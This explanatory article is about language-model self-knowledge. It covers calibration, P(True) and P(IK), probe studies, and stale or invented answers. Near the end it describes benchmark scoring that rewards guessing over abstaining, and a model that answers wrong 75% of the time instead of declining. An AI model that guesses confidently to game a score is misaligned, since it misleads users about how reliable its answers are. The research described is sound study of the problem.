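# Can language models estimate how often their own knowledge is wrong or out of date?

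## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them factual questions every day, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for self-assessments, which are signals from the model itself about whether it has the fact or has answered correctly. A self-assessment can be, for example, a stated percentage, a hedge, or a refusal to answer.

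The literature often calls this ability self-knowledge. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) uses the term for a model's ability to estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct. Anyone can measure this by marking the model's answers and comparing the results with its estimates. The term implies nothing about consciousness or inner experience. Similarly, "belief" is shorthand for the answer a model tends to give to a question.

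Most tests of self-knowledge are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. In one such test, described on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, asked several Claude models factual questions from 41 subjects and sorted the replies into correct answers, errors and refusals to answer. Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also made slightly more errors, so it must have declined less often. A model can know more facts without being any better at declining to answer when it doesn't know.

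### How a model comes by its facts

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model works through a very large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

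$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token that in fact came next. The loss is small when the model gave the real continuation a high probability. Suppose that many web pages give 9 pm as the closing time of a town's swimming pool. Weights that connect the pool's name with "9 pm" predict those pages better than weights that do not, and training moves towards them. Nobody enters the closing time in a database, and the weights hold no source or date beside it.

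*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked small models as they learned about invented people. Each person had a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, described in many differently worded biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn about, while circuits formed that link a name to its attributes. Only after that did the models learn facts about individuals. The tests used wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so a correct answer showed that it had learned the fact and not just the sentence. These models were tiny by commercial standards and the biographies were far tidier than the web, but larger models probably also compress their training text lossily, keeping some of the information in their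 weights and losing the rest. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing facts from training text into a model, found that the model kept both learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, then release it with fixed weights. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, for instance, a model ID refers to the same unchanging model for as long as the ID exists. Neither conversations nor web searches change the weights. Search results enter the prompt as extra text, which the model can use for that reply.

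Cost and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model had already learned, make it hard to keep large models current by training them on the news. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons why major updates are rare. Zucchet and colleagues observed this forgetting when they trained their models on new people. Performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back into the training data only partly helped.

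A released model has a training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model, so by early October 2026 its training text missed more than five months of events. A model's knowledge can also be less reliable for the months just before its cutoff. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but that its knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. Developers report these dates themselves, and outside tests often find different cutoffs.

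### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks a model when the town pool closes. At least four different self-assessments are possible.

- *Can I answer this?* Here the model has only the question to go on. Kale puts it to models by showing them a problem, telling them not to solve it, and asking for the likelihood of success from 0 to 100%.
- *Is this answer correct?* Now there is a particular answer, say 9 pm. In Kale's experiments the model sees the question together with the answer that it has just produced, and gives the probability that the answer is right. Having an answer to inspect can help, since some mistakes show only once they are on the page.
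- *Has this fact changed since training?* A model may have learned the closing time correctly, from many sources, and still give a wrong answer today. To judge that risk it would need some idea of when its training text ended, what the date is now, and how often pools change their hours. None of this is part of the fact itself.
- *What share of my beliefs would evidence contradict?* This is a question about a collection, such as the closing times of 1,000 pools. A model might estimate correctly that 150 of them are out of date and be unable to name a single one. It might equally well rank the 1,000 from safest to most doubtful and have no idea how many are wrong.

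The answer to the last question is a contradiction rate, which has a definite value only after someone has fixed the set of beliefs, the date and the evidence. A good result on any one of the four questions is weak evidence about the others. Most of the research tests how well models judge single answers to questions whose answers do not change, and these results are easy to overinterpret.

### Four ways to be wrong

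The pool can also illustrate where wrong answers come from.

| Source of error | What the training text contained | True closing time | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Nothing about the pool's hours | 9 pm | None, or a guess |
| Learned wrongly | 8 pm, from a mistaken online directory | 9 pm, then and now | 8 pm |
| True then, changed since | 9 pm, which was correct | 7 pm, after the council cut the hours | 9 pm |
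| Invented | No mention of 10:30 pm anywhere | 9 pm, then and now | 10:30 pm |

An outdated answer like the one in the third row is a stale belief. An invented answer, which was not true at any relevant time and came from no source, is a confabulation. One reply can be both "never learned" and "invented", because the first describes a gap in the model's knowledge and the second describes what may fill it. Many writers use "hallucination" more broadly than "confabulation". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply it to plausible falsehoods in general.

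In their best-known example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also explain why we should expect such errors after pretraining even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular one cannot work it out. Statisticians have long used the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen, and Kalai and colleagues apply this method to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities fit the training text well, in a particular technical sense. A model that always replied "I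 don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would no longer resemble the training text. The theorem also treats the set of true statements as fixed, so it does not cover facts that change later.

Large bodies of text contain errors, and models trained on them learn and reproduce some of those errors. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out".

The "never learned" category is hard to apply because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing words, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to name the band that played its first gig at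 the Boardwalk club but not say where Oasis first played, or the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning steps they could not recall 25–33% of them. Many apparent gaps in knowledge are therefore failures of retrieval. However, the study used only facts that do not change, from a source that developers are likely to favour in training, so the result may not hold for obscure or changing facts such as the opening hours of a municipal pool.

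Outdated knowledge can also affect more serious questions. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt, although an EU regulation of February 2024 had made that level the legal limit. The example is imperfect, since American and European rules can differ at the same time. Still, it illustrates a real concern, because the question did not ask for a date or a regulation, and the advice relied on an outdated fact without any warning.

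These differences matter for self-assessment because the errors may not produce the same signals. The small models of Zucchet and colleagues gave confident wrong answers about people who were absent from their training text, but their confidence was lower overall than for people who appeared in it, so a confidence score can help detect these errors. A stale belief has no obvious signal of this kind, because the model learned 9 pm from good sources, just as it learned the facts that are still true.

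### Measuring confidence

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1. It may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or from a percentage it states in its reply. For a model that answers $N$ questions, $c_i$ is its confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. We can compute all the usual measures from these two lists alone.

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right:

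$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p \text{ that it uses.}$$

Of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% should be right. The standard summary of the departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

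$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Because all the answers fall in one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals that gap, |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use this case in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* to show that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers. They point out that a model can push its expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy.

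What the constant 70% lacks is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win. With ties counted as half a win,

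$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ the confidence in the wrong one. Seventy right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. If the model gives 70% to everything, all 2,100 are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, which is pure chance. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. As a rough guide, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) treats values between 0.5 and 0.7 as low to marginal ability and values above 0.7 as moderate to high. The same measure works for any other two classes, for example facts that have changed and facts that have not.

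The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For the model that always gives 90%, the score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.25. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Here the calibration part is 0.04, the square of the 0.20 gap, and the refinement part is 0.21, the penalty for giving every answer the same confidence. Correcting the 90% to 70% removes only the calibration part, so the score falls to 0.21.

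The next table compares these two models with two more imaginary ones. All four get the same 70 answers out of 100 right.

| Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that gives 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones has the worst calibration in the table but perfect discrimination. (Its ECE would drop from 0.31 to 0.17 if both confidence levels were in one bin, and this sensitivity to binning is a known weakness of the measure.) Someone with time to check 30 of the 100 answers could catch every error by checking the 30 with the lowest confidence. With the model that gives 70% throughout, users know how often it is wrong but not which answers are more likely to be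 wrong, so they would have to check 30 at random and would catch nine errors on average.

Matching confidence to average accuracy is therefore different from telling right answers from wrong ones, and it is easier to fix. Given some marked answers, a developer can relabel 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, which makes the badly calibrated model ideal. But if a model gives every answer the same confidence, relabelling cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it does not take into account what the confidence numbers mean. That seems right when someone acts on the number itself, for instance by weighing a 10% risk of error against the harm from a delay, but wrong when the task is to decide which answers to check.

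Each of these scores also depends on the questions asked. Suppose the model that always gives 70% confidence answers 100 questions about opening hours, many of which have changed since its training, and gets 40 right. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, although the model itself has not changed.

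## Can a model predict whether it will answer correctly?

Early evidence suggested that models could not predict whether they would answer correctly. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, examined T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, and found that the probabilities these models gave their answers were a poor guide to how often the answers were right. But in July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models could judge their answers quite well if the questions came in the right format. Later studies still use the two measures the paper introduced, P(True) and P(IK).

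The study used four models of the same design, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights). Each was pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Except in one short experiment, the models had no training beyond pretraining, so they only continued a text. To get an answer from such a model, one writes "Question:", the question and "Answer:", and the model continues from there. Putting some solved examples first usually helps. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or 20-shot if there are 20 examples. Zero-shot means there are none. These models are long out of date, so their scores are not a guide to how current systems perform.

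### Choosing among given answers

The simplest test used multiple-choice questions. A typical question is "Who was the first president of the United States?", with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The model's next token should be one of the letters, so its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Kadavath and colleagues ran this test on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and LogiQA (logic problems). They took the option with the highest probability for each question and sorted these predictions into ten bins of equal size to compute the expected calibration error (ECE).

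The largest model was well calibrated on all of these sets, and calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained solved examples, although it was typically good without them. Within BIG-Bench, there was no noticeable link between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, where its accuracy was low. These results were published mostly as curves, with few exact values.

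These results depended on the format. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default layout, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its answer in full. One reason is that the same answer can be written in many ways. A model that is sure who the first president was may divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so the probability of any single version doesn't reflect how sure the model is. With lettered options, each answer corresponds to one token.

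Replacing the last option with "none of the above" revealed a more serious weakness. A model can choose between Obama, Washington and Jackson by seeing that Washington is the best of the three, but to use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether any of the options is right. On MMLU, the change cut accuracy sharply and made calibration much worse for that option. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and neither 5 nor 20 solved examples fixed this. This matters in ordinary use because people who ask a factual question rarely supply a list that is certain to contain the answer.

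The models did better when they had to judge one answer at a time. The researchers paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the models whether each answer was true or false. The largest model was again well calibrated, except for probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. However, random wrong answers can be easy to spot, and a model's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible.

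In the one short experiment with assistants, the researchers tested models that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of training that rewards replies people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated. Such training tends to pile probability onto the responses that earn the most reward, so the probabilities no longer reflect how likely an answer is to be right. A simple correction removed most of the problem on three different evaluations. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

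$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature evens them out. The researchers used $T = 2.5$ throughout. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76% and one of 99% to 86%. The correction changes how confident the model appears without changing how it ranks the options. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

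### P(True): judging its own answer

Multiple-choice tests supply the answers. In the next experiments the model had to produce an answer itself and then rate it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question. The researchers sample the answer at temperature 1, so repeated attempts can differ.
2. They show the model the question again, with its answer as a "proposed answer", and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
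3. They read off the probability of "(A)". This is P(True), the probability that the proposed answer is correct.

They applied this to five main sets of tasks. Three require short answers: TriviaQA (trivia questions), LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage), and a set of arithmetic problems. The other two require longer answers: GSM8k (solving school math problems in writing) and HumanEval (writing short computer programs).

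In a second version, the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. For example, when asked for the third US president, it might have produced James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. It then had to say whether "James Monroe" was correct. The list gives the model alternatives to compare and shows that Jefferson came up twice.

Models had more trouble rating their own answers than rating answers supplied by a test. A wrong answer that a model has just produced is, almost by definition, one that it rates as plausible. A further experiment supports this explanation, since models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

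The results also show why it helps to distinguish calibration from discrimination. With a standard prompt containing six worked examples of mixed kinds, P(True) from the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, for instance, almost all answers got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Adding examples from the same task improved calibration considerably and changed the AUROC much less. The examples apparently improved the model's use of the probability scale more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

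Seeing the other attempts improved performance on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with mathematics solutions and programs. The combination of 20 examples and five attempts gave the best Brier scores. (For small models these scores can flatter. A model that gets nearly every program wrong earns an excellent Brier score just by rating everything close to 0%.)

Users may care most about how accurate the answers are when P(True) exceeds 50%. The largest model's answers above that threshold were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them. That conclusion fits their data, which cover only models up to 52 billion parameters and tasks whose answers could be marked automatically.

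P(True) is more about the answer than the model, because it estimates whether a statement is correct, and one model can estimate it for another model's answers. The researchers pointed out that their models had no explicit way of knowing whether they had written the proposed answer themselves.

They also tried a method that asks the model nothing about its confidence. A model that knows an answer should give much the same reply each time, and one that is guessing should vary. This is the idea behind output consistency, which describes how strongly repeated answers concentrate on one answer. They measured the spread of answers $A$ to a question $Q$ by the entropy

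$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(A \mid Q)\bigr],$$

estimated from 200 samples per question. On TriviaQA, questions that the model answered correctly did tend to have lower entropy. On HumanEval, however, the method worked less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. Varied answers are a sign of ignorance only if there is just one way of being right.

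### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it would answer correctly. Pretraining does not provide a ready-made signal for this, so Kadavath and colleagues trained one. They added an output to the model, called a value head, that produces a probability at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. They had also tried asking the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but dropped this approach after early experiments showed no major gains.

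The training labels came from the model's own performance. For each TriviaQA question they sampled 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". If $p$ is the predicted probability, the loss on these 30 items is

$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = 20/30$. The training therefore pushes P(IK) towards the share of attempts that succeed, in this case two thirds. That share can differ from what we would ordinarily call knowledge. If the task is to name a number between 1 and 100 that is not prime, a model that picks numbers blindly will succeed about three quarters of the time.

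On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. A question counted as known if more than half of the model's attempts were right. The researchers then tested how well this carried over to other kinds of question. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming together. Neither version was trained on GSM8k.

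| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

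A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were far from its true success rates. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. The trivia-trained model did worst on LAMBADA, where it gave low probabilities to nearly all passages. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always giving 50%. P(IK) was mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks, but on GSM8k, broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Larger models transferred better to new tasks, but using P(IK) as a probability still required graded examples of the same kind of question.

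Newer models show a similar pattern. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes applied after the model had read the question, but before it wrote anything, predicted whether it would answer correctly. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Mathematics was again harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8k.

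### Adding a document or a hint

If P(IK) predicts success, it should depend on everything in the prompt. A model that has never learned a fact can still answer correctly if the prompt contains a document with the answer, so adding that document should raise P(IK). A signal that only recognised obscure topics would stay low, because the question is as obscure as before.

Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Its P(IK), the probability it assigned to knowing the answer, was 18%. This rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Relevant articles also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The model had been trained to estimate P(IK) only on questions without articles, so it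 had not learned to raise its estimate whenever a document appeared.

A rise alone could mean that any relevant-looking text increases confidence. An experiment with hints tested this more strictly. The researchers added partial solutions to GSM8k problems, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. They also tried misleading hints, taken from the model's own failed attempts, and irrelevant hints, taken from a different problem. The misleading hints partly fooled the model but produced lower P(IK) than good ones, while the irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). P(IK) therefore responded to the content of the text, but imperfectly, and a plausible document with a wrong or outdated answer might well raise it too.

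### The model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

P(IK) might only estimate how hard a question is for models in general. A system that had learned that questions about capital cities are easy and questions about minor medieval bishops are hard could predict fairly well whether nearly any model would answer correctly, without any information about what that model had learned. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tried to settle it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. One had gone through a high-quality collection four times, and the other had gone through it once, mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web pages.

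A and B mostly got the same trivia questions right and wrong, so the informative cases were the 650 that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. A averaged 46.3% on its own group and 40.8% on B's, while B averaged 47.7% on its own group and 40.9% on A's. These differences are small, but difficulty alone cannot explain them, because both models should then have given higher scores to the same, easier group.

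Another explanation is that each model had trained on a record of its own successes and failures. A's P(IK) could reflect patterns in that record, such as A being good at literature, which another model could also learn from it. To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Model that makes the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
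|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model A predicted its own success no better than model B predicted A's, but B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, by 0.026. If B were simply the better predictor, it should also have predicted A's success better than A did, so there is some sign of an advantage from self-prediction. That advantage averages only 0.013 across the two models, and it comes from a single pair. Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging.

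Later studies have strengthened the objection. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two much larger models from different developers, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. This is limited evidence, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. In a more informative experiment, where the predictors also saw the answers, they trained one small model on the records of eight models and compared it with versions each trained on a single model's record. Given the same amount of data, the shared predictor was better for all eight models, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. Evidently, much of what makes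 an answer likely to be right or wrong is common to many models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Their models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, where whatever predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. They therefore trained probes on all the questions but scored them only where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with A and B. In this subset of factual questions, probes that read a model's own activations did better than probes that read another model's. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact. They found no such advantage in mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly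 on the problem itself.

The effect on factual questions was small. On TriviaQA, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The published margins imply that on these disputed questions, where self-knowledge would have been most useful, even the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6, not much better than chance.

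A model's activations can also carry separate signals for a problem's general difficulty and for the model's own chance of solving it. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied about 4,000 mathematics competition problems whose difficulty for school students is known from exam results. Probes recovered this human difficulty from a model's activations with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ordering. They recovered the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but this signal still predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) likewise reports that activations reflect human ratings of difficulty better than ratings based on language models' results, though its comparison uses two different sets of problems.

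P(IK) probably reflects mostly how difficult a question is for many models, and to a small extent what the particular model has learned. This distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, as long as the wrong answers are to hard questions. It matters when the model gets an easy question wrong. For example, most people in a town may know when the pool closes, and many web pages may give the time, but a model's answer may be out of date if the council has since changed it.

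### Answers that change

None of these experiments covered that case. They marked answers against fixed keys, which also determined the training labels for P(IK). The label "I know" meant that the model's answer matched the key. If the key gives 9 pm as the pool's closing time and the model answers 9 pm in all 30 attempts, training pushes P(IK) towards 100%, even if the pool now closes at 7 pm. A model that had learned the new time would get the label "I don't know".

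Many trivia questions carry no such risk. For example, one of the study's sample questions is about the muscles between the ribs, and its answer won't change. But TriviaQA dates from 2017, and some of its answers have changed. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, identified the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the current ones. By July 2025, the answer key was out of date for about 37% of these time-sensitive questions. The figure is approximate because a manual check found their retrieval to be right about 90% of the time. Depending on the model, the old key marked an up-to-date answer as wrong on 9% to 20% of the time-sensitive questions. That share was presumably smaller in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues ran their tests.

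"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" acknowledges that its analysis does not distinguish between the truth and what people say. A P(IK) (the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer) of 95% for a question about who holds a public office therefore predicts that the model will give the name in the answer key, and nobody checked whether that person was still in office.

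## How well do recent models judge their own answers?

Kadavath and colleagues could read their models' token probabilities and train a new output into them. Users of commercial models such as Claude usually get only text, so most tests of these closed models rely on what the model writes. In one kind of test, researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number, which is called verbalised confidence. In the other, scored abstention, the model may decline to answer, and its score depends on when it does.

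Verbalised confidence gives more detail than abstention, because it ranks the answers and lets us compute both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC. Abstention only divides the questions into two groups, and the division depends on the model's caution as well as its self-knowledge. If two models are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but one answers when it is at least 50% confident and the other only when it is at least 90% confident, the second will decline more often. Abstention is closer to ordinary use, though, since few people ask a chatbot for a percentage.

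### Asking for a percentage

In an October 2026 study, Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their confidence on each question, answer it with step-by-step reasoning, and then estimate their confidence again. He used 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 math problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
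|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

When the models rated their confidence after answering trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a margin of error of about 0.05, where 0.5 is chance. The gains over rating confidence before answering were within the margins of error. Claude's confidence ratings were much closer to its actual accuracy than GPT-5.4's, but were still only a modest guide to which answers were wrong.

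These values are well below the AUROC of 0.86 that the largest model of 2022 reached on trivia with P(IK). But that model had been trained on a record of its own successes and failures, while Kale asked models without this training. Outdated entries in TriviaQA's answer key may also have lowered the scores a little.

In mathematics, Claude's estimates were no better than chance before it answered, but the AUROC rose to 0.79 when it had a solution to look at. In logic, its estimates were worse on both measures after it answered. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty. His limit of 450 tokens per reply, a few hundred words, may also have contributed by cutting some solutions short.

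Both developers have released newer models since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and these results may not hold for them.

Kale also tested the models in Marathi, the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra. Translating the questions had little effect on the ECE, which rose by at most 0.05 and sometimes fell. The models did much worse on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events. One asks where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

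| Model, local Marathi questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Before answering, both models ranked the local questions little better than chance, and their ECE was far higher than on trivia. Kale cautions that local knowledge alone may not explain the gap, because the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways. For example, people marked the answers by hand and could give partial credit. Still, few sources report these local facts, and it is a concern that the models' confidence did not match their accuracy on them.

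He also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 84% before answering and 76% after. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the annotators put an answer in that category only if the model had stated the invented fact confidently, and they counted hedged answers as knowledge gaps.

Models also may not use a confidence scale as intended. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each reply, and told them to report 0 if they had given no real answer. The typical model did so after only 36% of its abstentions. Some Claude models often reported values like 95% instead, plausibly meaning that they were confident in the decision to decline. If so, pooling these numbers with the rest would mix confidence that an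 answer is correct with confidence that declining was the right choice.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by declining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who want their models to rank highly therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

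Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, which sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. They compare two OpenAI models from 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

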